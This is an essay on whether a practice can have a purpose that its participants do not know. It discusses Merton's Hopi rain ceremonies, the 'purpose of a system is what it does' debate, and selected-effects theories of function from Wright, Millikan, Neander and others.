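# Whether a group's objectives can be inferred from a strategy its members do not understand

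## What it means for a practice to have a purpose nobody in it knows

An *unwitting strategy* is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group keep up and pass on, and that systematically produces a result although they cannot say that it does, or how. People hold festivals, avoid foods and follow office procedures for reasons of their own, and many of these practices regularly bring about something else. Sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers disagree about whether such a result can count as the practice's purpose, and about how an observer could tell.

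The best-known example is the American sociologist Robert K. Merton's discussion of Hopi rain ceremonies in *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957). The Hopi are a Pueblo people of northeastern Arizona. Meteorologists agree that the ceremonies do not produce rain, and many observers had dismissed them as superstition. Merton objected that this label does not explain why people continue the practice. He looked instead at what a ceremony does for the groups that conduct it. It gathers their scattered members at intervals for a common activity, and Merton, following the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, suggested that expressing shared feeling on such occasions strengthens the unity of the group. If so, participants who intend to bring rain also strengthen their group. Merton offered this only as a possibility, based on other observers' accounts, and did not compare villages with and without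 the ceremonies.

Merton wanted to stop sociologists from confusing people's motives with the consequences of what they do, because the two can vary independently. He called a consequence a *manifest function* if it helps some specified unit (a person, a subgroup, a whole society) to adjust or adapt, and the participants intend and recognise it. A *latent function* helps in the same way, but the participants neither intend nor recognise it. Because each definition combines intention with recognition, Merton has no name for a helpful consequence that participants recognise but don't intend. For example, villagers might know that a ceremony brings their relatives home but hold it only to make it rain.

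### Four answers to "what is the ceremony for?"

The question sounds like a single question, but it has at least four answers, depending on what the asker means by "for".

| Term | Meaning | Answer for the rain ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Anything a practice brings about, wanted or not | Solidarity, if Merton is right, but also tired dancers and days away from the fields |
| Intention | An aim that a person represents and acts on | Rain, on the participants' own account |
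| Selected function | The effect for which people kept or copied the practice in the past | Solidarity, but only if solidarity is what kept the ceremony going |
| Objective | A result a system steers towards, so that its behaviour changes when circumstances change what would reach it | Unknown until somebody sees how the ceremony responds to a change |

A practice's effects are the easiest candidates for its purpose to find, but there are far too many of them. Merton counted only the helpful ones as functions, but a helpful effect can still be an accident. Calling solidarity the selected function of the Hopi ceremony means claiming that the ceremony lasted because it produced solidarity, and other histories would fit the same facts. Merton wrote in the 1968 edition, in a passage collected in *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, that a custom that persists probably benefits either the whole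 society or a subgroup powerful enough to keep it in place. Whiteley (1988) argues in *Deliberate Acts*, a study of the Hopi village of Oraibi, that leadership there rested on control of ritual knowledge. The ceremonies may therefore have lasted because they kept the leaders in their position, with solidarity as a by-product. Nobody could tell which history is right by watching one performance.

To show that a group has an objective, we also need evidence that it would adjust its practice if something else met that objective. If a weekly market began to bring the scattered families together, a village that was somehow steering towards solidarity could let the ceremony shrink, while people who wanted rain would dance as before. A dependable irrigation canal should have the opposite effect. Merton's account of the Hopi contains no observation of this sort.

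Merton came closer to one when he discussed conspicuous consumption, the economist Thorstein Veblen's name for buying costly things to display wealth. He argued that if expensive goods stopped raising their owners' status, buying habits would change severely, in ways a conventional economist would not foresee. This claims that the practice depends on its effect, which is much stronger than claiming that it has one. But this is a thought experiment, and even if buying habits did change, there would be two possible explanations. Buyers might be tracking status and adjusting to it, or the habit might die out over time among people it no longer rewards. The example is also an awkward fit for Merton's definition, because he describes the gain in status as gratifying to those who receive it, and it is hard to see how it could gratify them if they didn't recognise it at all.

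### Whether, whose and which

Arguments about hidden purposes often fail to distinguish three questions: whether a practice has a purpose, who or what has that purpose, and what the purpose is. Answering one does not answer the others.

A practice may have no purpose. Merton criticised anthropologists who assumed that every lasting custom must do something useful, and he thought that only investigation could show whether a given custom does. He also insisted that the investigator name the unit for which a custom is functional, since the same custom can help one group and harm another in the same society. Naming that unit identifies a beneficiary, who need not be the *owner* of an objective, meaning the member, designer or group that has it. For example, a farmer may benefit when a late frost ruins a rival's crop, though he did nothing to bring it about.

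The history of Oraibi shows why it matters to keep these questions separate. In September 1906 one faction of the village, the Friendlies, drove out the other, the Hostiles, and within three years departing villagers had founded two new villages, Hotevilla and Bacavi. The explanations that Whiteley reviews did not allow for the split having been planned. The anthropologist Mischa Titiev blamed the weak ties between Hopi clans. R. M. Bradfield blamed erosion, which he calculated had destroyed some 800 acres of the best fields, a third of the total, in the five years before the split. Just before publication he learned that two older Hopis remembered the erosion as coming afterwards, so he blamed a long run of dry years instead.

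Whiteley's Hopi consultants gave him a different account. When he asked how far the people of Bacavi had recreated the old ceremonies, the question puzzled them, because leaving those ceremonies behind had been the whole point. In *Deliberate Acts*, Whiteley argues that religious and political leaders from both factions conspired to cause the split in order to overturn a ritual order they considered corrupt. If so, the quarrel served the leaders' purpose of ending the old order. Most villagers would have thought they were arguing about sending children to school and about Hopi independence, and so would have carried out the leaders' strategy without understanding it.

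Clemmer (1988), reviewing the book, was not persuaded. He argued that the events to be explained cannot be the main evidence for what caused them, and that corroboration has to come from outside both the events and the leaders' supposed wishes. He also asked what the leaders meant to put in place of the old order. If they wanted to dismantle authority, it is odd that Bacavi's leader went on to rule by his personal and ritual power. The objection about evidence applies well beyond Oraibi. If the only evidence that anyone wanted the ceremonies to collapse is that they did, claiming a purpose adds nothing to reporting the collapse. Whiteley also has Hopi testimony, but he gathered it more than seventy years after the split, when the community might well have come to believe that the disaster had been planned.

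### Two senses of "about"

People also ask what a practice is "about", but this word is ambiguous. In philosophy, *aboutness*, or intentionality, is the power of minds and mental states to represent or stand for things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. A belief that it will rain is about rain. Words and pictures also have this property when people use them to convey what they think. *Intentionality*, a glossary entry from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, distinguishes this property from intention. Someone who dreads a drought has a thought about drought but doesn't intend to cause one.

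Hopi ritual art is often about rain in this sense. The Carnegie Museum of Natural History describes figures of katsinas, the spirit beings who bring rain, with stacks of clouds on their heads and sashes on which each knot represents a cumulus cloud and the long fringe represents falling water. An embroidered cloud stands for rain even in a drought. A real cloud "means" rain only in the sense that smoke means fire, and Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, notes that theories which try to explain thought through such natural regularities have had great difficulty explaining how a thought can be wrong. The link between a ceremony and solidarity is, so far as Merton shows, a regularity of this kind, which lets an observer infer one from the other. An aim is different because people can have it without achieving it, as the dancers do when they seek rain in years when none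 falls.

The economist Robin Hanson uses "about" in its everyday sense in his formula "X is not about Y". His blog post *Politics isn't about Policy*, on Overcoming Bias, lists examples such as "Medicine isn't about Health" and "School isn't about Learning". He means that people commonly give Y as the reason for most X behaviour, but some other function, Z, drives that behaviour more. He illustrates this with politics. High-school students happily elect class presidents without much idea of what policies a president could influence, and the vote settles which social factions stand higher. Hanson thinks that adult voters likewise treat policies mainly as clues to a candidate's character and loyalties.

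The formula means that Z explains more of the behaviour than Y does, though Y may still explain some of it. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *‘About’ Isn’t About You*, Hanson complains that readers take it as an accusation and reply that they personally care about policy. Even if they do, the general pattern could hold. Hanson also says that many people are well aware of Z and prefer to keep up the pretence, which puts his cases outside Merton's definition of a latent function. The original post gives little evidence for its interpretation of politics and leaves most of its list undefended, though Hanson later argued for the general view in a book with Kevin Simler.

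The rain ceremony can be about rain in one sense and not in the other, without contradiction. Its songs, costumes and prayers represent rain, even if something else explains why people keep holding it.

### How much the participants understand

Merton's example requires that the Hopi not recognise what their gathering does, which is doubtful. According to the Carnegie Museum of Natural History, the Hopi believe that rain comes if everyone gathers for the ceremonies and does everything correctly, and not otherwise. They therefore gather knowingly and deliberately to bring rain. EveryCulture's *Hopi* describes the ceremonies as also keeping the world in harmony. Hartman Lomawaima, a Hopi whom the museum quotes from 1996, said that bringing water was only part of the picture. He spoke of the friendships that katsinas make by giving gifts, and called this "a way of keeping the whole thing together".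 That comes close to a participant describing Merton's latent function in his own words. Anthropologists had by then been visiting the Hopi for more than a century, and his remarks cannot show what dancers of earlier generations would have said. Still, an observer who has not asked the participants should not assume that none of them knows what the practice does.

Understanding of a rule comes in degrees, from following it, to knowing that it works, to knowing why it works. Even knowing what to do and when may take great learning. *Ritual Knowledge in Hopi Tradition* (Glowacka, 1998) reports that all members of a Hopi community gain some ritual knowledge through initiation, while the leaders, who prepare for a lifetime, hold the most detailed knowledge. The rule may also leave out some of what matters. Merton advised fieldworkers to write down regularities that participants do not notice,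 because these often point to the latent function.

Knowing that a practice works means connecting it to a result, which people can do without knowing why it works. By Merton's account, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant were at this stage during the roughly two and a half years they spent studying how lighting affected output. Output rose both among the workers whose lighting they changed and in the control group, so something about the arrangement other than the lighting was raising production. The researchers only later began to look for the reason, by examining how the experiment affected the workers' relations with one another and their view of themselves.

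Each degree is relative to a particular result. Hopi leaders have a developed account of why a ceremony brings rain, in which, as Glowacka explains, a leader's purity of heart can make it effective. But they might have no account of how the ceremony binds a village together. People who follow an unwitting strategy know the rule but not why following it produces the result in question, and in the purest cases they do not know that it produces that result. Some members may also know more than others, so the claim that *nobody* in a practice knows its purpose has to hold for its best-informed member. If the leaders know and the followers do not, as Whiteley believes of the Oraibi split, the strategy is unwitting only for the followers, and its purpose may simply be what the leaders intend.

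When nobody in a practice knows its purpose, asking the participants will not reveal it, so anyone who attributes a purpose needs other grounds. One is the practice's effects. On this view, if the ceremony regularly produces solidarity, then solidarity is its purpose. Another is selection, on which solidarity is the purpose only if producing it kept the ceremony in existence. A functional explanation must then include how the benefit sustained the practice. The third is predictive success. An observer supposes that the village is pursuing solidarity, predicts what it would do under new conditions, and keeps the supposition as long as the predictions come true.

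## Inferring purpose from effects: "the purpose of a system is what it does"

People who infer a practice's purpose from its effects often quote the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". It comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, to companies and governments. Jose (2022), in *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or...*, traces it to Beer's 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. Beer argued there that a good observer works out a system's purpose from its actions and the state they lead to, and that it is pointless to claim a system's purpose is something it consistently fails to do.

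Beer's own examples are half joking. In one, his car needed spare parts, and the manufacturer moved parts between garages so slowly that other things broke before his garage could finish the repair. He guessed that the manufacturer wanted to limit the money tied up in stock, but to Beer, as a customer, the arrangement was a system for not supplying spare parts. He granted that such conclusions might be absurd, but he thought they supported his view that observers impute purposes to systems. Jose agrees that the observer assigns the purpose. If so, Beer and the manufacturer could both be right about the parts system, and neither would have discovered its real purpose. Many people who repeat the slogan want a stronger conclusion. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, advises readers to start by assuming that a system's results are precisely what somebody designed it to produce.

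Beer used the slogan against people who judge a system by the intentions behind it. In a speech at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he recommended it as a better starting point than attributions of good intention, moral judgement or ignorance of the circumstances. A blog commenter called Rob suggests that Beer, as a consultant, used it to answer clients who told him their systems did not achieve their stated purpose, but resisted change by restating that purpose. Anyone who continues a system while knowing its results has tacitly accepted them. Rob compares such clients to a man in a well-known joke who gets another cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat his outdoor cat, and whose neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes. This is Rob's reconstruction, not Beer's own account, but it makes sense of a slogan that otherwise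 looks like an odd definition.

The American environmental scientist Donella Meadows gave a more careful version in *Thinking in Systems*, writing that purposes are "deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals". If a frog turns right, then left, then around, and catches a fly each time, its purpose has to do with catching flies, not with turning. If a government proclaims its interest in the environment but spends little money or effort on it, environmental protection is not its purpose.

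Both inferences rest on more than results. The frog's movements vary while its catch stays the same, which is a reason to think that it moves in order to make the catch. The evidence about the government is what it spends, so by Meadows's test, a government that spent heavily on cleaning its rivers and failed could still have clean rivers as a purpose. Meadows is less careful elsewhere, when she writes that a system can have purposes that none of its members intend. Her example is drug addiction and crime, which result from the separate aims of addicts, dealers, bankers, governments and others. But she describes this result only as behaviour that nobody wants, and it isn't clear whether she counts it as a purpose. Berrisford, in *Meadows' generalizations*, complains that she blurs functions with purposes, and perhaps aims with outcomes.

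### Failures and side effects

Some people take the slogan literally. The engineer Bill Livingston, who heard Beer speak in 1986 and claims credit for the acronym POSIWID, writes in *POSIWID stands for Purpose Of System Is What It Does* (2022) that what a system does is its purpose by definition. He adds that he has never met a counterexample, but there can't be any if the claim is true by definition.

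In April 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued against the slogan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by applying it literally and drawing absurd conclusions. A cancer hospital cures about two thirds of its patients, so its purpose would be to cure two thirds of them. The New York bus system emits four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, so its purpose would be to emit carbon dioxide. The Ukrainian military's purpose would be to get stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of any army that loses a war would be to lose it.

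The hospital tries to cure everybody but often can't, because cancer is hard to cure. The city runs buses to carry people, and the exhaust is a side effect. Anyone who counts every effect as a purpose can't distinguish aims from failures or side effects. Alexander thinks this is harmful in arguments about the police. If the police solve few crimes, someone can use the slogan to conclude that they exist to tolerate crime, and if officers beat suspects, that they exist to intimidate people. Such a conclusion might be true of a particular force. But the force might also be failing at a hard job, or tolerating brutality that its leaders don't want, and anyone who relies on the slogan rules out these possibilities without investigating them.

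One commenter defended even the hospital claim, arguing that the hospital is designed to cure 66% of its patients given its money, its doctors and the approved drugs. Alexander replied in a second post, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, that a hospital would eventually adopt a cheap and easy policy that raised its cure rate, but would never adopt one to bring the rate back down from 70% to 66%. We would expect this behavior from a hospital that aims to cure as many patients as possible, not from one that aims to cure exactly 66%.

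The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Meadows quotes, objected to the idea of a side effect. He thought people use the term for effects they did not foresee or don't want to think about, and that these no more deserve the adjective "side" than the principal effect does. He is right as far as causes go, because the same engine moves the bus and produces the exhaust, but we can't infer from this which of the two the city wants.

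Alexander imagines a government department that exists to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible, and has a vast network of pipes along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. Like the bus system, it emits gas and helps people to travel, but nobody would say that the two have the same purpose. In his version the amounts would presumably differ. But even if the department were managed so badly that its totals exactly matched those of the buses, the bus company would want a clean engine and the department would not. We therefore cannot determine what a system is for from a list of its effects, even if the list is complete and gives exact amounts.

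### Repairing the slogan

Many of Alexander's commenters thought the slogan contained an insight but disagreed about what it was, and he counted nine readings. The better readings add another kind of evidence to the system's effects.

On the most popular reading of the slogan, if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people don't change it, an observer should consider that it may have a hidden purpose at which it succeeds. People had time to correct the result and didn't, which is evidence beyond the result itself. Alexander agrees that a hidden purpose is worth considering, but he points out that a system can also fail because its problem is hard or because special interests have diverted it. For example, people sometimes say that San Francisco's charities preserve homelessness because their income depends on it. As Alexander understands it, some groups there build shelters while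 others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does what it claims to do, but their efforts cancel out, so homelessness persists without anyone pursuing it.

This repair also assumes that people know what the system does. The man in the joke knows that coyotes eat his cats, and even he accepts this only because he wants to have a cat. People who follow an unwitting strategy don't know what it does, so their carrying on isn't evidence that they accept the result.

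Beer's remark about consistent failure suggests a more modest rule, that a system's purpose cannot be something it constantly fails to do. Charles Lehman defended this rule in reply to Alexander. It is weaker than the slogan, though Alexander considers the two equivalent, because it can only rule out possible purposes and never shows that an effect is a purpose. It has no absurd consequences for the buses, since they do carry people. Under this rule, an observer needs to see results before believing an official aim.

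Alexander's counterexample is Iran's intelligence agency, which constantly fails to stop Israel from infiltrating and attacking the country's nuclear programme. An observer who supposes that the agency is trying to stop this will expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli communications. An observer whom the rule forbids to suppose this has no reason to expect these actions rather than any others. Alexander does not report what the agency has done, and an agency that only wanted to look busy might question staff too. The example still defeats the rule, because people can keep trying to do something they constantly fail to do. The rule would also exclude rain as the purpose of the Hopi ceremonies, although the dancers say they want rain.

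Other defenders appeal to incentives. Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, applies the slogan only where a system's structure, rather than the difficulty of its task, explains the outcome. Civil servants may see themselves as driving rapid change, but their organisation encourages caution and slowness, so Reddy takes what it does as the best guide to its purpose. Applying the slogan then also requires asking whether the system could get a different result by changing its own structure, which the cancer hospital mostly couldn't.

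Alexander thinks ordinary English can already describe the case by saying that the civil service has the goal of rapid change but perverse incentives prevent it. Reddy replies that goals belong to individuals and purposes belong to systems. An institution's founders, leaders and staff may all want different things, and averaging their goals might produce one that nobody has. He prefers to look at what the system reliably produces and which problems it solves, as people do with a thermostat, or with a bird's wings, which nobody designed.

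Reddy has a good reason not to equate a system's purpose with any one person's goal. But a structure can have effects that aren't its purpose, as when a badly designed bridge collapses. A list of effects also doesn't show which one is the purpose. The wings enable flight, but they also add weight and cast shadows. Biologists single out flight because of what they believe about the past, specifically why birds came to have wings.

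Incentives can also conflict with an official aim. Another commenter cited Pournelle's Iron Law of Bureaucracy, which he took to mean that people who get paid to solve a problem gain an interest in prolonging it. Alexander asks in reply whether fires would decrease if a city abolished its fire department. Presumably they wouldn't, but this shows only that the department does more good than harm. It could put out most fires and still neglect prevention to protect jobs. An investigator would have to find out how firefighters respond when prevention threatens their jobs.

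In July 2025 a former employee of Meta proposed defining the purpose of a system by what it rewards people for doing, rather than by its effects. Meta talked about connecting people, but it judged its staff by how much time they got users to spend looking at screens and clicking on advertisements. Google Search, where the same person had worked, mainly rewarded staff for making search useful. This proposal handles side effects well. Presumably no police department rewards officers for shooting innocent people, so such shootings are not its purpose, even if they happen often. The proposal also gives investigators something definite to examine, because many organisations have explicit criteria for judging their staff.

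But managers can design rewards badly. The former employee knew a hospital doctor who was assessed on whether patients felt cared for, whether they received diagnoses of treatable conditions, and how much the hospital could bill. The former employee concluded that these things were the hospital's purpose. Critics replied that an organisation can have one purpose and reward another by mistake. They also argued that rewards at one level can mislead an observer about the whole. A political party, for example, may reward fundraisers for donations because it needs money to win power and change policy. The former employee answered that an organisation may reward a stand-in for its goal if it also checks that people aren't undermining the goal by pursuing the stand-in. This is reasonable, but it means an observer has to know whether anyone corrects the rewards when they go wrong, as well as what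 the rewards are.

Another participant in that discussion started from a remark by Kevin Simler, Hanson's co-author, that things persist because they help renew themselves. By this definition, a system's purpose is whatever it does that keeps it going. A bus service's purpose would include carrying passengers, which helps secure next year's buses, but not emitting carbon dioxide. Providing jobs might also count if the workers' lobbying protects the service. This definition adds a causal path from the effect back to the practice, which can exist even if no participant knows about it.

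However, stories of this kind are easy to invent, as the rival histories of the Hopi ceremonies show, so an observer needs evidence that the feedback operated before using it as an explanation. Even real feedback may not give a system a purpose. In a nuclear arms race, each country's weapons give the other a reason to build more, but Alexander finds it strange to call the race the purpose of a system made up of the two countries.

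The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested asking whether a system would readily switch to a way of achieving its good effects without the bad ones. This test does not depend on how the system survives. She adapted it from the Catholic principle of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a bad effect but must not intend it. She thinks a cancer hospital would switch, but the system under the National Environmental Policy Act, the American law on environmental reviews, would not. The test requires a claim about what the system would do in circumstances that may never arise.

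Alexander found the test interesting but saw that it is difficult to apply when people in an organization want different things. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The board, the junior staff and the donors might support the change while the chief executive opposed it, and the charity's actions might be a compromise among them all. To predict what the charity would do, an observer would need to know how these people make decisions and who can overrule whom. They may also share no single purpose.

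## Functions fixed by past selection

Philosophers have generalized the biologists' reason for calling flight the function of wings into the theory that a thing's function is the effect that helps explain why it is there. They call such a theory *etiological*, meaning that it concerns causes, or a *selected-effects* theory. An observer can use it to pick out a thing's function from its many effects without asking what anybody wanted.

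### Being there because of an effect

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the idea its modern form in a 1973 article, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with decisively reorienting the debate. According to Wright's analysis, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the function of X is Z if and only if both Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z.

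A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. Ancestors whose hearts moved blood well survived and left offspring with similar hearts, and nobody needed to want blood to circulate. Doctors now listen to the noise for signs of disease, but animals had hearts long before there were doctors. Wright's "because" also covers effects that somebody had in mind, as in the example that *Function and Teleology* gives of windscreen wipers, which manufacturers fit to cars because wipers clear water.

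The analysis also covers cases that nobody would call functions. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go. On Wright's analysis, the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him, because the grip causes the current and continues because of it. Wright conceded this in 2010 and added the requirement that the effect be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect. The same example counts against the suggestion that a system's purpose is whatever keeps it going.

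Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) avoids the problem by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, an item has a *proper function* F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features it copied from them, and it exists because they did F. The man's grip is not a copy of earlier grips that conducted electricity. Other philosophers had treated Millikan's account as a version of Wright's, but she denied any overlap. Wright allowed that a heart might be there because of what it does now, and she objected that he never explained how a present fact could cause something to be there now.

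Millikan defines an item's function by its history, so an item can have a function that it cannot perform. A diseased heart is still for pumping, and a mating display is for attracting mates even if most displays fail. She therefore rejects accounts based on what a thing can do now. Beer's rule that a system's purpose cannot be something it constantly fails to do also needs correcting, because an item can constantly fail to perform its function as long as some of the items it descends from succeeded.

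Millikan says many customs have proper functions, and a yearly ceremony is, in her sense, a copy of the previous year's. If meteorologists are right, no Hopi ceremony has ever produced rain, so by her definition rain can't be the ceremony's selected function, even though the dancers intend it. Solidarity could be, if earlier ceremonies produced it and that led people to repeat them.

Most versions of the theory also require competition. In the standard formulation, as Buller gives it, the trait must have been selected for over alternatives. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a dissertation that applies the theory to cultural practices, likewise relies on selection from a variety of options. If every village in a region had always held the same ceremony, we couldn't say that it had been selected over an alternative. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because penguins descend from birds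 that flew but their flippers are no longer for flying. Similarly, a ceremony might have spread because it gathered families but survived more recently because it kept certain leaders in power.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober used his young son's toy to show how selection can favour one property and carry others along with it. *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017), a blog post, quotes his description from 1984. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom. When the child shakes it, the balls fall as far as they can, and the smallest reach the bottom.

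The smallest balls also happen to be green. Green balls ended up at the bottom, so there has been selection *of* green balls. But there has been selection *for* smallness only, because the balls passed through the holes due to their size, and their colour had no effect. "Selection of" describes what the process leaves behind, while "selection for" identifies the property that made the difference. In the heart's case, pumping corresponds to the balls' small size and noise to their green colour.

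We could confirm this by painting a small ball red and a large ball green, then shaking the toy again. Otherwise, we would have to look at the holes, since every ball at the bottom is both small and green. Someone who studies a surviving custom often has only the survivors to examine, like the balls at the bottom of the toy. If every surviving ceremony both unites its village and strengthens its leaders, we can't tell from their survival which effect kept them going. The investigator needs villages where one effect occurred without the other, or direct evidence of why people continued the practice.

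The trait that selection favored is harder to identify in organisms than in a toy that sorts balls. *From Toys to Games* points out that one trait may spread only because it is linked to another that helps its bearer survive and reproduce. Lewens (2009), in *The natures of selection*, argues that there is no principled answer to which features of a population count as contributors to fitness. The toy has one set of holes, which anyone can inspect, but a village might lose a ceremony through drought, conversion, migration or boredom, and a feature that protects the ceremony against one of these may be irrelevant to the others.

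### What the frog's signal means

Sober's distinction rules out properties that made no difference to selection, but it helps less when several descriptions each mention a property that did make a difference. The usual example in philosophy is a frog. When a small, dark, moving object passes, the frog's visual system produces a signal and the frog snaps at the object. The signal might mean that there is a fly, some food, or just something small, dark and moving. Which of these it means determines when the frog is mistaken. A frog that snaps at a dark pellet rolled past by an experimenter has made a mistake if the signal means food, but not if it means something small, dark and moving.

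The frog's history seems to support all three. Its ancestors benefited from snapping at small dark moving things because these were often food, and much of that food was flies.

Millikan starts with the part of the frog that uses the signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022 revision), she holds that the mechanism that fires the tongue has the function of getting food. In the frog's ancestors, it did this in the normal way only when the signal coincided with food. On her view, the signal therefore means that frog food is present, not that a fly is, presumably because another kind of edible insect would have served just as well.

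The philosopher Karen Neander starts with the part that produces the signal. The frog's visual system reacts to size, darkness and movement, but it can't detect nutritional value. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so Neander takes the signal to mean that something small, dark and moving is present. On her view, the frog can still make mistakes. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

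Critics object that Millikan's account makes the signal mean too much. A frog gains nothing from eating an infected fly, or from catching a fly while a crow stands over it, so on her account the signal should perhaps mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of signalling them. But the eyes receive no direct information about nutrition either, and by appealing to what they can detect, Millikan moves closer to Neander's view. Neander's answer also fits better with scientific theories of vision, according to which the brain represents the visible surface of an object before anything deeper. However, she offers it only for perception, and it wouldn't work for thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow doesn't cause those thoughts.

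The choice between Neander's and Millikan's descriptions depends partly on what we want to explain. Neander's predicts what the frog will snap at, including pellets, while Millikan's explains why snapping was useful. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* lists this indeterminacy as the main objection to theories that base meaning on function, and papers such as *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* still propose solutions.

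Anyone who names the function of a practice must likewise choose among its effects. Suppose solidarity did keep the Hopi ceremony going. The ceremony gathered scattered families, which made them feel closer. Closer families shared food in bad years, and sharing food helped the village survive. This history would support an anthropologist who said that the ceremony was for gathering people, for solidarity, for insurance against hunger or for survival.

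The philosopher David Papineau proposed a way to choose one link in the chain when he faced this problem with desires. He looks for a thing's *specific function*, which is its immediate effect at the lowest level of analysis where the thing still appears as a single part. For the ceremony this might be gathering people, but philosophers disagree about whether his rule gives a unique answer even for desires. Describing the whole chain is probably safer than insisting on one link. Two anthropologists who name different links may agree about everything that happened. But if one thinks the ceremony survived through solidarity and the other thinks it survived through the leaders' power, they are describing different chains, and evidence could show that one of them is wrong.

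### Functions without a history

Some philosophers think that functions have nothing to do with origins. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines a part's function by what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. Relative to an analysis of that capacity, a part's function is to do something if it is able to do it and the analysis correctly explains the capacity partly by citing this ability. For example, a worker's function on an assembly line is whichever of his abilities we cite to explain how the line makes its product. The heart's function is to pump, relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste.

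We could also analyse the circulatory system's capacity to make a throbbing sound, and then the heart's contribution would be noise. Cummins replies that this analysis is hardly worth giving, since the parts make sounds much like the sound of the whole. An analysis is more interesting when simple parts, organised in a complicated way, produce a capacity quite unlike their own, though he admits that this is a matter of degree.

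Cummins mentions societies and social institutions among the things scientists need to analyse in this way. An anthropologist who explained how a village holds together through a drought could give the ceremony a function without knowing anything about the ceremony's history, which is an advantage where there are no records. But Millikan objects that clouds would then have the function of making rain in the water cycle, although clouds have no purpose. She accepts that clouds *function as* rain producers and thinks Cummins has explained this expression well. She thinks purpose is different, because a thing can have a purpose and fail at it, while Cummins requires that a part be able to perform its function.

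Cummins also rejected the claim that an effect can explain why a trait is there. His example was the contractile vacuole, a small sac that freshwater protozoans use to expel excess water. Some marine protozoans also have one, although they tend to lose water. Both kinds have the sac because their genes specify it, and mutations change those genes regardless of what the sac does. Selection can eliminate organisms with bad genetic plans, but it doesn't produce those plans. Cummins concluded that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence.

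He is right that pumping doesn't explain how the first heart arose. But he grants that functions can help explain why a type of organism has not died out. An etiological theorist can build on this, since hearts are common today partly because earlier hearts pumped. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* also disputes his conclusion and proposes combining the two approaches by adding a historical constraint to his kind of analysis. His objection is weaker against customs, because people can see how this year's ceremony went and change next year's, so a custom's effects can alter the plan itself.

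A more famous objection concerns an exact duplicate of a person that forms by accident. Philosophers call it Swampman, after Donald Davidson's version of the story. In Millikan's version, scattered molecules happen to form your exact double. Its heart pumps blood just as yours does. But the heart is not a copy of anything, so by her definition it isn't for pumping blood, and the double's eyes aren't for seeing. Many people find this conclusion absurd.

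Millikan accepts the result. She is trying to identify what underlies the cases to which people apply the word "function", as chemists did when they found that water is H2O, rather than to describe how people use the word. The double's heart is like fool's gold, which looks enough like gold to mislead people. A thing's present abilities are good evidence that it has a function but don't give it one, just as turning litmus paper red is good evidence that something is an acid but doesn't make it an acid.

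Swampman is imaginary, but some real practices also lack a history. Suppose the people of a new town invent a harvest dance for fun, and it happens to unite them. If the organisers had designed it to do so, Millikan would allow the dance a *derived* function from the start, based on their intention. Without that intention, uniting the town isn't yet the dance's function, but it starts to become one when people repeat the dance because it united them the year before. It seems wrong to me to insist on ordinary usage here, since an observer of the first dance has no evidence that unity is more than a lucky effect.

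Millikan's requirement that things be copied might also exclude too much. Some things last without producing copies, such as a court that has sat for two centuries while rival courts closed. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, therefore lets a trait acquire a function by helping its bearer reproduce or persist more than others in the same population. The theory can apply to the brain, which keeps some connections and loses others without copying them.

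Too many things may then have functions. Hard boulders outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks the function of their hardness is to make them last. Garson's later paper *Functions and Populations* (2024) defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Courts that compete for cases meet this definition, unlike boulders that weather side by side. Persistence alone is still not enough for a function, so a ministry with no competitors wouldn't acquire one just by surviving, however effectively it protected itself.

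### From a function to an objective

An observer who has established a trait's selected function can't conclude from it that the animal has an objective of the same kind. The function explains why the behaviour exists, whereas an objective is something the animal steers towards.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species in which the two differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise. At that hour the snorf, which eat kimu, are hunting in the valley below. The mutation spreads only because it keeps kimu away from snorf. But if someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu with the mutation will eagerly approach it.

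Millikan holds that the kimu's brain state represents the absence of snorf, while Neander's theory implies that it represents red. Whichever is right, the flag shows that the kimu aren't pursuing safety. Avoiding predators is why kimu climb the hill today, and in that sense it is what the climbing is *for*, but it is not one of their objectives.

Pietroski stipulated how the kimu would behave, but people are a real example. Human sexual desire exists largely because it led to children, yet couples use contraception to satisfy the desire without having any. They would not do this if they were trying to reproduce. Some people also want children, but that is a separate desire, and they may want two whom they can look after well when they could have had eight. Evolutionary psychologists summarise this by saying that animals execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness.

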